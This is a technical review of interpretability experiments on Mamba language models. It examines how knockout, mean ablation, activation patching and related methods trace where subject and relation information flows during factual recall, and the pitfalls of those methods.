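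Mamba does not need the convolution for every kind of retrieval. In a second task, the sequences came from a grammar, and related symbols were not always adjacent. Mamba could learn this task without a convolution, though less well than with one. The largest model without it gave the right answer an average probability of 93.4%, using its SSM layers to do what the convolution had done. These are small models trained on artificial data, and both tasks require finding something in the prompt, whereas "Beats Music is owned by" requires recalling a fact from training. The results show that a Mamba model can depend on the convolution, but they do not establish that factual recall depends on it.

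Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how the pretrained 370-million-parameter Mamba model completes ordinary English sentences. One prompt begins with "Friends Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", has them go to an office, and ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct next word is "Lucas", the only name that occurs just once. The model chose the right name about 96% of the time. Several experiments suggested that layer 39 of 48 is a bottleneck, and in that layer the contributions that persisted in the state came from the tokens just after the names.

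This could mean that an earlier layer had moved the names, or that the convolution in layer 39 did so itself. To find out which, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso intervened on each of the convolution's taps, which read the current token, the previous one and so on. They replaced each tap's contribution with its value from a prompt that contained a different name. The tap that mattered was the one reading the previous token, at the position just after a name. The convolution in layer 39 therefore shifts names forward by one token before the layer's SSM uses them.

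They confirmed this by editing the SSM's input only at the tokens after the names. Subtracting the average value for one name and adding the average for another made the model prefer the new name more than 95% of the time. In the example, the SSM appears to read "Lucas" mainly from the "and" that follows it, so zeroing only the entry for "Lucas" in layer 39 would not block this route.

It is unclear why the model shifts names. For names of several tokens, the information seemed to be just after the first token, although this came from comparing vectors, not from an intervention. If factual recall works similarly, the leak would depend on the subject's length. For "Beats Music", the information would be at "Music", which a subject block covers. For a one-token subject, it would be at the next word, which often belongs to the relation. Blocking the relation could then lower the probability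 of the answer partly by removing information about the subject.

### Closing the remaining routes

The following table shows the compromise involved in each way of closing these routes within a single layer. In all cases, the source's information can still arrive through other layers or through tokens that received it earlier.

| Intervention | Convolution route | Decay route | Who loses the source |
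|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the source's entry | Open | Open | The chosen reader |
| Also zero the entries for the next three tokens | Mostly closed | Open | The chosen reader, which also loses those tokens |
| Zero the source's entry and replace the taps that read the source | Closed | Open | The chosen reader, and other later tokens in part |
| Replace the source's value before the convolution | Closed | Closed in Mamba-1 | Every later token |
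| Subtract the source's share as estimated by LATIM | Approximately closed | Open | The chosen reader |
| Run the convolution and SSM twice | Closed | Closed in Mamba-1 | The chosen reader |

The simplest addition is to zero the entries for the next three tokens too, which can work when the subject is far from the end of the prompt. One of Endy and colleagues' examples is "Where is South by Southwest? It is located in". If each word and the question mark are single tokens, this would remove the entries linking "in" to the subject and to "? It is", but keep those linking it to "Where is", "located" and itself.

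In "Beats Music is owned by", only three tokens follow the subject. Blocking them as well would leave "by" with no sources, so the experiment could not separate the subject from the relation. Some of "Music" would still get through, because the skip term passes on the last token's own blended input. For longer prompts, a control run that blocks only the three neighbours can show how much of the drop comes from losing them, but it can't distinguish their own contribution from the subject information they carry.

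Replacing individual taps is more precise. To keep "Beats" and "Music" out of everything that "by" reads, a researcher would replace five contributions to the convolution: two at "is", two at "owned" and one at "by". The words "is" and "owned" would keep their own contributions, but their changed inputs would enter the shared state, so "owned" would also read an altered "is". In a longer prompt, every later token would also read these altered inputs.

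Sharma and colleagues' mean ablation acts before the convolution, so it removes all source-specific information from both the convolution and the SSM. In Mamba-1, it also removes this information from the decay, because the layer computes the step size after the convolution. In Mamba-2, a researcher would have to replace the step size as well.

Every later token loses access to the source token, so a drop in performance does not show that the last token depended on it. The layer's output at the source token also changes.

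Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used values from another prompt instead of averages, because such values are closer to what the model normally encounters. They replaced the convolution's input at every position in a layer to stop the tokens from exchanging information about the task. Starting with all layers blocked, they reopened the most helpful layer, then the next, until accuracy reached about 90%. Every resulting set of reopened layers included layers 15 and 39. The method doesn't remove information that the two prompts share, such as the presence of a name at a certain position.

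Pitorro and Treviso's LATIM takes a different approach. It divides a layer's output into shares that belong to the individual tokens, including what each token contributes through the convolution. Leaving out the gate and output projection, the share of source *j* in the output at reader *i* is

$$y_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{r=0}^{3} M_{i,j+r}\; f(w_r\,a_j),$$

where entries with *j* + *r* > *i* are zero and the diagonal entries include the skip term. For "Music" and "by", the sum has four terms, one for each SSM input that contains "Music". Zeroing the matrix entry removes only the term with *r* = 0. Pitorro and Treviso use the shares to explain predictions, but a researcher could subtract a share from the reader's output as a more complete knockout.

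The function *f* stands in for SiLU and has to split SiLU's result into separate parts. Of the options Pitorro and Treviso tried, applying SiLU to each part separately gave the smallest error. In the example where "Music" and "is" each contribute 1, this assigns 0.73 to "Music". Subtracting that share from the actual result of 1.76 leaves 1.03, while recomputing the result without "Music" gives 0.73. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average difference between the real layer output and the sum of the shares rose from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

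The error disappears if the model has no SiLU after the convolution. Pitorro and Treviso gradually removed it during further training on roughly a billion tokens. The retrained model scored 83.3 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 83.6 for a model that received the same extra training but kept SiLU. The loss is small, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, and the researcher is then no longer studying the original model.

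In LATIM's exact version, the shares add up to the layer's output, but subtracting a token's share is still not equivalent to removing the token. LATIM treats the mixing matrix as fixed, although the matrix's decays, writes and reads depend on the tokens. In the worked example without a convolution, the share of "Music" is 1.6. Subtracting it leaves 3.2, the same as the ordinary knockout, whereas removing the token gives 4.4.

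A researcher could avoid both problems by running the convolution and SSM twice in each layer of the window, once as usual and once with the source's value replaced by an average before the convolution. The blocked reader's output would come from the second run, and every other token's from the first. Because the second run recomputes SiLU and the step sizes, the researcher doesn't have to divide anything into shares. In Mamba-2, the second run would also need a replacement step size at the source.

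This would about double the computation in those steps, but the computation would still grow only in proportion to the length of the text. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Endy and colleagues report trying it. The result would still depend on the replacement value chosen, as in any mean ablation.

### What the simple block can establish

Endy and colleagues reply to Sharma and colleagues' objection that just zeroing the entries reproduces the patterns known from Transformers, in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. This is a good answer to the worry that the method can't detect anything. If the convolution could deliver all the necessary information on its own, zeroing the entries should have little effect, so a consistent drop in particular layers is evidence that the model uses them.

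When zeroing an entry lowers the model's performance, the convolution may still carry information about the subject. If it does, the drop may understate how much the last token depends on the subject in that layer. How much the convolution carries may also vary with depth. A curve of performance by layer could then reach its lowest point where the convolution contributes least, rather than where the model transfers the most information.

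Knockout results are therefore harder to compare across architectures. Masking an edge in every head of a Transformer layer closes all direct routes between the two positions in that layer, while zeroing the corresponding entries in Mamba leaves some open. If the probability of "Apple" fell by 40% in both GPT-2 and Mamba, the two models might still depend on the subject to different degrees.

Two statements in Endy and colleagues' paper partly obscure the problem. They attribute the difficulty to "convolution and softmax layers", but Mamba's SSM has no softmax, and Sharma and colleagues were concerned about SiLU. In discussing the method's limitations, Endy and colleagues also list both the convolution and the gate as operations that treat tokens independently. The gate does, but the convolution combines neighbouring tokens.

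A direct test would compare ordinary knockout with a more complete block on the same prompts and layers. If the curves were nearly identical, the leak would hardly matter for factual recall. Sorting the prompts by subject length could also help, since one-token subjects should leak more if the names in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's model are typical.

Mamba-3 is another possible comparison because it has no separate short convolution and because zeroing a matrix entry blocks both of the source token's writes for that reader. The decay route remains, however, and each token also determines how strongly the previous token's second write enters the state. If the entry for "is" were zeroed, "is" would therefore still have some control over how much of "Music" later tokens receive.

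*Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that adding the short convolution back slightly worsened Mamba-3's performance. Leaving it out made small synthetic recall tasks somewhat harder to learn but did not harm retrieval on more realistic tasks. Most other high-performing models of this kind still have a short convolution, so knockout will have the same leak in them.

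## What blocking found in Mamba

Two teams have blocked information paths in Mamba while it recalls facts. Sharma and colleagues blocked the paths from a source token to every later token, while Endy and colleagues blocked only the path to the last token. Both found that in its later layers, Mamba depends on information from the subject, as the Transformers tested earlier do. Their results for the other tokens are harder to reconcile.

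### Hiding a token from all later tokens

Sharma and colleagues studied a Mamba-1 model with 2.8 billion parameters and 64 layers. They sampled 700 facts from six relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the company behind a product. They applied their mean ablation in ten consecutive layers around a chosen layer and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer.

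| Tokens replaced | Where the answer became less likely | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All non-subject tokens | Early-middle layers, by up to 50% | Information about the relation moves to later tokens |
| All subject tokens | The early layers, and again around layers 43–48 | The model first combines the subject's tokens and later passes the result on |
| The last subject token only | Around layers 20–21, and again in later layers | The model needs the full subject by then to recall facts about it |

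After layer 30, replacing only the last subject token had an effect similar to replacing the whole subject, but weaker. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the last token doesn't always hold all the information about the subject. Their model splits "Eiffel Tower" into "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and the first three tokens give more information about which tower it is than the last.

The first drop for the subject has another possible explanation. A Mamba block has no separate MLP, so the path through the convolution and the SSM also does some of the processing at the subject's own position. Replacing the path's input disrupts this processing as well as the transfer between tokens. Testing single-token subjects would help separate these two effects, because such subjects have no tokens to combine. If the first drop were just as large for them, the team's interpretation would be wrong or at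 least incomplete.

### Checking the result with activation patching

The same team also ran activation patching on 400 facts from these six relations. They started with a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", for which the model predicts "basketball". They then replaced the subject with Pelé, which changes the answer to "soccer", and restored one internal value from the original run. The indirect effect of that value is the share of the lost probability that it brings back:

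$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.60 with Jordan, 0.10 with Pelé and 0.35 after the restoration, the indirect effect is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.5. When the subject is swapped, the input stays natural text, unlike when Meng and colleagues added random noise in their GPT-2 experiments.

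Restoring the residual stream had a strong effect at the last subject token in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The second result is expected, because the last token's stream already contains most of the computation by then. The layer where this effect appears is more informative. Restoring the last token's stream made almost no difference up to layer 46, but after that its indirect effect jumped to 1.

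This fits the later drop in the blocking experiment. If a ten-layer window runs from five layers below its centre to four above, only the windows centred on layers 43 to 48 contain all of layers 43 to 47. We would expect a drop at these centres if subject information could cross in any of those five layers, because only blocking all five would then do serious harm. The drop's start and end are approximate, so this calculation shows only that the two experiments are compatible.

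To test whether information reached the last token through its convolution and SSM, Sharma and colleagues restored the token's stream but kept the outputs of both components as they were in the run with the wrong subject. In layers 47 to 50, this significantly reduced the indirect effect, so the last token was apparently still receiving important information through this path. SSM outputs had a large indirect effect only in the late layers, as attention outputs do in GPT models.

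Mamba's early layers looked less like a Transformer's. In Pythia-2.8b, a Transformer of similar size, the MLP outputs mattered at the last subject token but not at the end of the prompt. No component of Mamba showed this pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were very weak. The blocking and patching results therefore agree better on when subject information reaches the end of the prompt than on which part of Mamba retrieves facts about the subject.

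Both experiments used the same model and the same six relations, so their agreement doesn't show that the result holds for other models. The blocking experiment also can't show whether the last token gets the information directly from the subject or through a token in between.

### Blocking only the last token

Endy and colleagues addressed both limitations. They tested three sizes each of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, and Falcon-Mamba, a seven-billion-parameter model based on Mamba-1. They later added three versions of Llama 3 and two of Mistral, which are more recent Transformers. In each model, they blocked the last token from reading the subject, the relation, the first token or itself, mostly in windows of nine layers.

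The main comparison used 672 prompts from COUNTERFACT that all its models completed correctly. Every model was tested on the same prompts, so none of the differences between the curves came from the choice of prompts.

| Source blocked | Transformers | Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in the late-intermediate layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | In GPT-2, a strong drop in the earliest layers that fades with depth | Drop in the later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in the later layers, then a rise |
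| First token | Large effect in nearly all models | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop in the later layers, then a sharp rise | No comparable dependence |

The subject result is the most consistent. It appeared in every model family and at every size, and it agrees with the earlier study of Mamba. In their single-prompt examples, Endy and colleagues place the sensitive band for the subject at a depth of about 70, presumably per cent. In a 64-layer model, this corresponds to a window beginning around layer 45. Sharma and colleagues found their late drop in windows centred on layers 43 to 48, or 67–75% of the depth.

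These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Endy and colleagues plot each window at its first layer and Sharma and colleagues plot it at its centre. A nine-layer window that begins at layer 45 has its centre at layer 49, so the two results still agree to within a few layers. The convention matters more for small models, because the four layers between a window's first layer and its centre are 6% of the depth of a 64-layer model but 17% of the depth of a 24-layer one. The same drop can seem to occur earlier in a small model than in a large one.

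### When the relation matters

The two studies seem to disagree about which layers the relation matters in. In the first, hiding the non-subject tokens did the most damage in the early-middle layers. In the second, Mamba's last token depended on the relation only in the later layers, which Endy and colleagues treat as a difference between Mamba and GPT-2.

Both results could be correct. In "Beats Music is owned by", "owned" might collect information from "is" in an early layer, and "by" might read it from "owned" in a much later layer. Hiding "is" from all later tokens would disrupt the early step, but hiding it only from "by" would not.

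A second possible explanation for the disagreement is the short convolution, which still passes information when an entry is zeroed. Relation words often come just before the last token, so the convolution may carry them to a last token such as "by" in the early layers without any drop in the second experiment. The mean ablation in the first experiment blocks this route. If so, Mamba may use the relation as early as GPT-2 does, and the apparent difference arises because the second experiment leaves the convolution open.

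To decide between these explanations, a researcher could run both blocks on the same prompts and add a third that also hides the relation from the last token in the convolution. An early drop under the third block would support the convolution explanation. Grouping prompts by the distance between the relation and the last token would also help.

Part of the contrast between Mamba and the Transformers, especially at the first token, could come from masking attention in GPT-2 but zeroing entries in Mamba. Differences in training data may also contribute. Llama 3 and Mistral broaden the comparison, but their training data doesn't match Mamba's either. Pythia would be a better control for training data because it was trained on the same text collection as the original Mamba models.

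### How many layers to block

Endy and colleagues repeated the experiment with windows of 1 to 15 layers. Wider windows caused larger, smoother changes, while narrower ones caused short spikes at particular layers. The critical region for the subject stayed in the late-intermediate layers for every window size. GPT-2's dependence on the first token was barely visible when they blocked one layer and became clearer as the window grew.

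Window size also explains why the smallest models seemed more fragile. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of a 24-layer model, such as the 130-million-parameter versions of Mamba, but only 14% of a 64-layer model. With narrower windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones, so Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for smaller models.

Matching the share of layers would not make the comparison completely fair. A window of 14% covers about three layers in the smallest model, which is the right choice if models pass on information about the subject within a similar share of their depth, but a window of nine layers is better if they need a similar number of layers. Testing a range of window sizes shows whether a conclusion depends on this assumption, and the conclusion about the subject does not.

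### A block that makes the answer almost certain

Knockout normally lowers the probability of the correct answer, but in one case it raised it. When Endy and colleagues blocked information flowing from the last token to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Falcon-Mamba showed a similar rise. By blocking one layer at a time, they traced the rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer. They call the result surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

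Taken at face value, it would mean that Mamba-1 encodes the answer with near certainty and that a single step in its last layer hides most of this information. The block may instead just raise the probability of whatever token the model already ranks first, though this is only a conjecture. Endy and colleagues kept only prompts for which that token was the correct answer, so a higher probability would always look like better recall.

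Suppose the model chooses among three tokens with scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 before the final softmax. Multiplying all the scores by the same factor greater than 1 keeps their order but gives the first token more probability.

| Probability of the correct answer | Original scores | Scores × 4 | Scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer has the highest score (2.0) | 51% | 87% | 99% |
| The correct answer has the second-highest score (1.5) | 31% | 12% | 0.7% |

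A factor of ten almost doubles the probability of the correct answer in the first row and reduces it to nearly zero in the second. A study that selects only prompts like the first would report a large improvement, even though the model gives the same answers as before and now assigns its wrong answers a probability close to 1.

The last layer is a plausible place for such an effect. No later layer can respond to the change, but Mamba still normalizes the residual stream before turning it into scores. Let *v* be the part of the last token's final vector that passed through the blocked entry, and *u* the rest. The normalization divides the vector by its overall size. If *v* adds the same amount to the score of every candidate, it doesn't affect the gaps between them directly, but it does make the vector larger or smaller. Removing *v* then multiplies every gap by

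$$k = \frac{\lVert u + v \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}.$$

For example, if *v* is three times as long as *u* and at a right angle to it, *k* is √10, or about 3.2. The block would make the model much more confident without removing any information that favours one candidate over another.

This could also explain why blocking the last token from itself has no comparable effect in Mamba-2. The extra normalization after Mamba-2's gate limits how much removing one large contribution can shrink the block's output. However, Mamba-2's probability also rises in the late layers when the relation is blocked, which this argument doesn't explain.

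The size of the surge is also hard to explain with a common factor. If the two best candidates have scores of 2.00 and 1.95, multiplying both by ten gives the first only 62% of the probability they share. Some of the 672 prompts probably have narrow leads like this, so the factor would have to be much larger than ten to push the leading candidate's probability close to 1 on every prompt. The last layer could instead be adding something more specific, such as support for common words like "the" that compete with the answer. Removing that support would then help the correct answer even when it ranks second.

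Several measurements could distinguish these possibilities:

- **Prompts that the model gets wrong.** If the block only increases confidence, the wrong answer should approach 100%. If it improves recall, the correct one should rise.
- **The gap between the two highest scores.** A common factor would multiply each prompt's gap by a similar amount and never change which token comes first. Removing support for particular words would shift the gaps instead, and could change the order.
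- **The final normalization.** A researcher could hold its scaling factor at the value from the normal run. If the surge disappeared, rescaling would be the cause.
- **Ordinary text.** A model that is merely overconfident should predict ordinary text worse, because it is often confidently wrong.

Endy and colleagues checked whether their choice of prompts affected the results. They repeated the analysis for each model on all the prompts it answered correctly, including those that other models got wrong, and found nearly the same patterns. This shows that the results don't depend on using only prompts that every model answered correctly. This check can't test the conjecture about confidence, because both sets exclude prompts that the model being analyzed answered incorrectly.

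Selecting only prompts that the models answer correctly also affects the measured drops in probability. If a block only made the model less confident, the probability of the correct answer would fall on prompts where it ranked first and could rise where it ranked lower. Halving the three scores in the example lowers the first probability from 51% to 42% but raises the second from 31% to 33%. A study that excludes wrong answers would measure only the fall. The selection also favours well-known facts. The 672 prompts are about 3% of COUNTERFACT, and even the weakest model in the main comparison can complete them, so information about less familiar facts might take different paths through the model.

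### Which channels carry the subject

An SSM layer has many channels, and some retain information for longer than others. Endy and colleagues used this difference in a method they call feature knockout, which blocks an edge in only some of the channels. In each layer, they ranked the channels by the learned part of the decay that doesn't vary with the text. They labelled the slowest-decaying third "context-dependent" and the fastest-decaying third "context-independent".

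They then blocked the last token from reading the subject in either the slow third or the fast third of the channels. Blocking the slow third produced nearly the same drop as blocking all the channels, while blocking the fast third had little or no effect. This held for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, and for the smaller versions they tested. When they blocked the relation, the first token or the last token instead of the subject, blocking either group had similar effects.

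The difference for the subject comes partly from the method itself. A matrix entry contains the product of all the decays between the source and the reader, so a fast-decaying channel usually retains little of a distant token. If the subject is five tokens before the reader, a channel that keeps 98% of its state at each token retains 90% of the subject's contribution, while one that keeps 30% retains 0.2%. Setting the second channel's entry to zero can change very little because it is already close to zero.

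This argument also predicts the result for the last token. An entry on the diagonal contains no decay, so fast and slow channels have no built-in difference when a token reads itself. The difference should be smaller for the relation, which is often close to the last token, than for the subject. The first token is usually far away, but blocking it has so little effect in Mamba that the groups can't differ much.

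A channel's decay depends on each token's step size as well as the channel's learned rate, so the learned rates don't fully determine the result. A channel with a high learned rate of 5 and step sizes of 0.01 keeps 95% of its state at each token, while one with a low rate of 0.5 and step sizes of 1 keeps only 61%. The first channel's learned rate would put it in the fast group, even though it has the longer memory on this text. The experiment therefore shows that the model's step sizes don't generally cancel out the learned rates.

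This result doesn't show that the slow channels are specialized for facts about the subject. To test this, a researcher could compare groups of channels whose entries for the subject are equally large, or rank the channels by how much of the subject survives. Blocking the middle third, which belongs to neither group, would also help. If that also produced a large drop, the channels would overlap in what they carry, and the slow third would be less special than it seems.

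Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational and suggest it could guide pruning, since the fast channels contribute little to the flow of information between tokens. The evidence for removing these channels is weak because the experiment blocked only what they carry from a few chosen tokens to the last one. Pruning would remove everything they do at every position, including any processing of nearby words.

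### A large weight on the first token and a small effect

Blocking the first token barely affected Falcon-Mamba in the knockout experiments, but the model's mixing matrices give that token a lot of weight. Nguyen and colleagues measured this on 170 texts of 16 tokens each, using 200 randomly chosen channels per layer. For each channel, they averaged the first token's weight across all positions and counted the channel as having an attention sink if the average was above 0.3. The share of such channels grew with layer depth.

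These results are compatible, because a token can have a large matrix entry, or a large attention weight, without the prediction depending on it. The threshold of 0.3 is hard to interpret in Mamba, where the weights in a row have no fixed total. An entry of 0.3 could be the largest in its row or much smaller than the others. The threshold also misses channels in which the first token has a strong negative weight. Nguyen and colleagues apply a softmax, which Mamba itself doesn't use, to the matrices they display, but they compute their sink score from the original entries.

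The experiments also cover different reading positions. The sink score averages over every position that reads from the first token, including the first token itself, while the knockout blocks reading only at the last position. Nguyen and colleagues measured the weights but did not test the effect of removing them. To connect the two results, a researcher could measure the size of the first token's contribution in Falcon-Mamba and then block it for the same texts, channels and reading positions.

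Jiang and Zhang (2026) did intervene on a related phenomenon in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, with very different results. They looked for channels in Mamba-1 and heads in Mamba-2 whose step size is especially large at the marker that opens a text. They then silenced the output of these units in all layers and measured how well the model predicted the first eight tokens after the marker.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-1 model, silencing the selected channels increased the loss by 2.13 nats more than silencing an equally large random set, which means the typical probability of the correct token was about eight times lower. In the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, the difference was 1.84 nats, or a factor of about six. Silencing the selected units also reduced the models' success at finding a piece of information in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 trials to none.

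Silencing a channel removes everything it carries, from all sources to all readers, while blocking the first token removes one edge, so this result doesn't mean that the last token reads heavily from the opening marker. The selected channels made up 29% of the total in the Mamba-1 model, so silencing them was a much larger intervention than a knockout. As a control in that model, silencing other channels with similarly high activity ruined retrieval just as completely, which also weakens the link with the marker. In Mamba-2, the same control left retrieval intact.

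Jiang and Zhang also found that Mamba-2 has more than one set of important heads. They selected a second set by a different rule, and in the larger model it shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first. Silencing the second set damaged the predictions after the marker at least as much as silencing the first. The first set had been selected for its step sizes, but changing them increased the loss by at most 0.16 nats, compared with 1.5 to 7.3 nats for silencing the set's output, so the step sizes were not what made those heads important.

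Jiang and Zhang conclude that researchers should recheck earlier attempts to locate functions in models whose channels share step sizes, including the work of Sharma and colleagues. That example doesn't fit well, because it used Mamba-1, where each channel has its own step size and Jiang and Zhang did not find the problem. The blocking experiments also located layers and tokens rather than heads. The warning applies better to feature knockout in Mamba-2. The slow channels there reproduce the full effect, but another set chosen by a different rule might do so too.

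### Models that combine recurrence with attention

No one appears to have directly replicated either team's Mamba knockouts. The closest extensions, both from 2026, study hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers such as Mamba. They test whether the attention or the recurrent layers retrieve information, mostly by replacing internal values with ones from other prompts instead of setting them to zero.

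In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested Falcon-H1, which contains Mamba layers, and Qwen3.5, which uses a different recurrent layer. They let each model read a context, kept only the memory stored by its attention layers or only the memory stored by its recurrent layers, and then asked it a question. With only the attention layers' memory, the models retained 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up an item from the context, but with only the recurrent layers' memory, accuracy fell to zero.

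The reverse was true for instructions about which language to answer in. The models kept 70–80% of their ability to follow these instructions with the recurrent state alone. With only the attention memory, they answered in the right language about 1% of the time, though they could still name the language when asked, so the information was available but did not control the answer.

Erasing one of the two memories puts the model in an unusual condition, which could cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the attention memory from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested by the second. Both memories came from ordinary text, so this result is stronger evidence for the division than erasure alone.

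*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) examined questions that need two steps. For example, a prompt states that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, then asks where the ball is. The model has to find "Alice", then use the name to look up the place. The researchers copied the last token's vector from this prompt into a run on a second prompt, in which Alice is in the garden. If the model then favours "garden", the vector contained the name but not yet the place. If it favours "office", the vector already contained the answer.

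In hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the name forward, and an attention layer then used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the change from name to answer, although only four of the 28 layers that mix information between tokens use attention. The first study also found that attention does most of the exact retrieval.

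Recurrent layers can contribute to retrieval too. Kale and colleagues changed a fact in the memory of the recurrent layers that follow the last attention layer. In four of the seven hybrids tested this way, the change raised the odds of the new fact as the answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The other three showed no such effect, and neither architecture nor training explained the difference. This is compatible with the zero accuracy in the first study, because recurrent memory can shift the odds a little when attention is working but may not be enough to produce the answer without attention.

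A pure Mamba model has no attention layers to take over exact retrieval, so these findings don't directly apply to it. They also concern facts given in the prompt, whereas completing "Beats Music is owned by" requires a fact learned in training. It remains open whether a hybrid model would bring "Apple" to the last token through its attention layers, its recurrent layers or both.

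## When a drop shows damage and not reliance

Suppose that blocking "by" from reading "Beats Music" lowers the probability of "Apple" by 60%. It is natural to conclude that the model relies on this path to recall who owns the company, but the conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The block removed only the intended information, in this case what the model knows about Beats Music.
2. The rest of the model ran as it normally does.
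3. The measured number tracks the behavior of interest, which is recalling the fact.

The first premise can fail because a token carries several kinds of information. Blocking "Beats Music" may also hide what language the prompt is in, or that it is about a company. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, raise this problem for models that process images. If accuracy falls when some attention heads can no longer attend to the image, those heads may carry evidence needed to answer the question, or they may matter for almost everything the model does. Kadir and Sonntag apply the same block to an image that contains the answer and to an unrelated one, and count only the difference between the two effects.

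This comparison turned out to be a weak control. The block hardly changed the answers for unrelated images, but the model presumably answered those poorly even without the block. A text version could avoid this problem with a second question that the model answers well. In "Beats Music is owned by Apple, and Paris is the capital of", the answer "France" doesn't depend on "Beats Music". If blocking "Beats Music" lowered the probability of "France" too, the block would be damaging the model's processing in general.

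### What the model receives instead

The second premise can fail because a network learns to handle only the values that occur in training. Blocking a path can create off-distribution values, meaning combinations that never occur in training, such as a last token that has received information about the relation but none about the subject. Later layers may then malfunction even if they didn't need the missing content.

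*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports this kind of damage in a small GPT-2 model. The prompts mention two people, such as John and Mary, and then repeat "John", so the sentence should end with "Mary". Certain heads find the right name and copy it, normally giving it 0.58 of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated "John" with "Mary", these heads worked as usual and copied "John", which was now the right answer. When they added random noise to the repeated name instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. The noise had removed information and also disrupted the heads that use it. Adding noise is not the same as a knockout, but Zhang and Nanda point out that ablations raise the same concern.

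*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a value can harm a prediction. Deletion is the loss of information about the current prompt. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put the model in a state that no training text produced. Only deletion shows that the model relied on the original value. How much of the drop comes from spoofing depends on the replacement.

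| Replacement | What later layers receive | What the drop estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The loss of everything the component contributes, even what it adds on every prompt, plus any harm from the zeros |
| Mean | The average over many texts | The loss of what is specific to the prompt, plus any harm from an unusual average |
| Resampled | The value from a random other text | The same loss, plus the harm from another text's information |
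| Counterfactual | The value from a matched prompt with one detail changed | The loss of that detail, plus the harm from the new one |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm, found by training | The smallest loss with which the model can do without information specific to the prompt |

Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 or 11 on three equally common prompts, and the harm is the squared distance from the original value. Replacing the output with zero causes an average harm of 100.7, compared with 0.67 for the mean and 1.33 for a random one of the three values. All three replacements hide which prompt the model was given, so nearly all the harm from using zero is spoofing. The mean is also the best constant here, but it usually isn't in a real model, where harm doesn't grow so simply with distance.

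Li and Janson compared these methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much harm as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Almost nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect was therefore spoofing. The choice of replacement also changed which components seemed important. The ranking from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from counterfactual prompts, compared with 0.590 for the ranking from zero ablation.

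Optimal ablation has its own bias, because the trained constant can supply anything that all the test prompts have in common. If every prompt is a question about which company owns something, the constant can give later layers the information that the answer is a company. A component that normally provides this information would then look unimportant.

Knockout doesn't fit neatly into the table. In a Transformer, masking rescales the remaining weights, so the head outputs an average of the other sources, not zero. In Mamba, setting an entry to zero is a zero ablation of one source's contribution. A researcher could instead replace that contribution with its average over many prompts, which would keep the part common to all subjects. Li and Janson's results suggest the drops might then be smaller, but they tested whole components, so the size of the difference for edges is unknown.

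*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) uses a block designed to keep the model closer to how it normally operates. Each token can then read only itself and the first token, which is often an attention sink and can absorb the freed attention weight. However, this block removes many more edges than an ordinary knockout.

Some evidence suggests that a better replacement shows more precisely which layers matter for factual recall. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on the 48-layer GPT-2, but replaced the subject with a trained constant instead of corrupting it with noise. Restoring the last token's attention outputs in layers 30 to 34 then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest recovery with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. These results agree with the original knockouts,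 in which the last token depended on the subject in the middle and upper layers.

### Does a localized drop rule out damage?

Endy and colleagues concede that knockout is "not ecological". It puts the model in a condition that doesn't arise in normal use, so any change in probability could come from the intervention itself. They reply that the drops occur in particular layers, which suggests that specific information is missing, because general damage should appear wherever the researcher intervenes.

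This only works if all layers are about equally sensitive to disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, found large differences in an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention. Disturbances of the same size relative to the residual stream lowered accuracy by 0.08 percentage points in one block and 0.58 in another. A fragile layer could therefore produce a localized drop even if the blocked path carried no information needed for the answer. Endy and colleagues' own results include a localized effect that is hard to explain as missing information, the surge towards certainty when they blocked the last token from itself in Mamba-1's final nine layers.

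A better argument for their conclusion is that blocking different sources in the same layers gave different results. In Mamba, blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer, while blocking the first token had little effect. If any disturbance would damage those layers, blocking either one should have lowered the probability substantially. However, a subject often has several tokens and may contribute more to the output, so blocking it may have been the larger disturbance.

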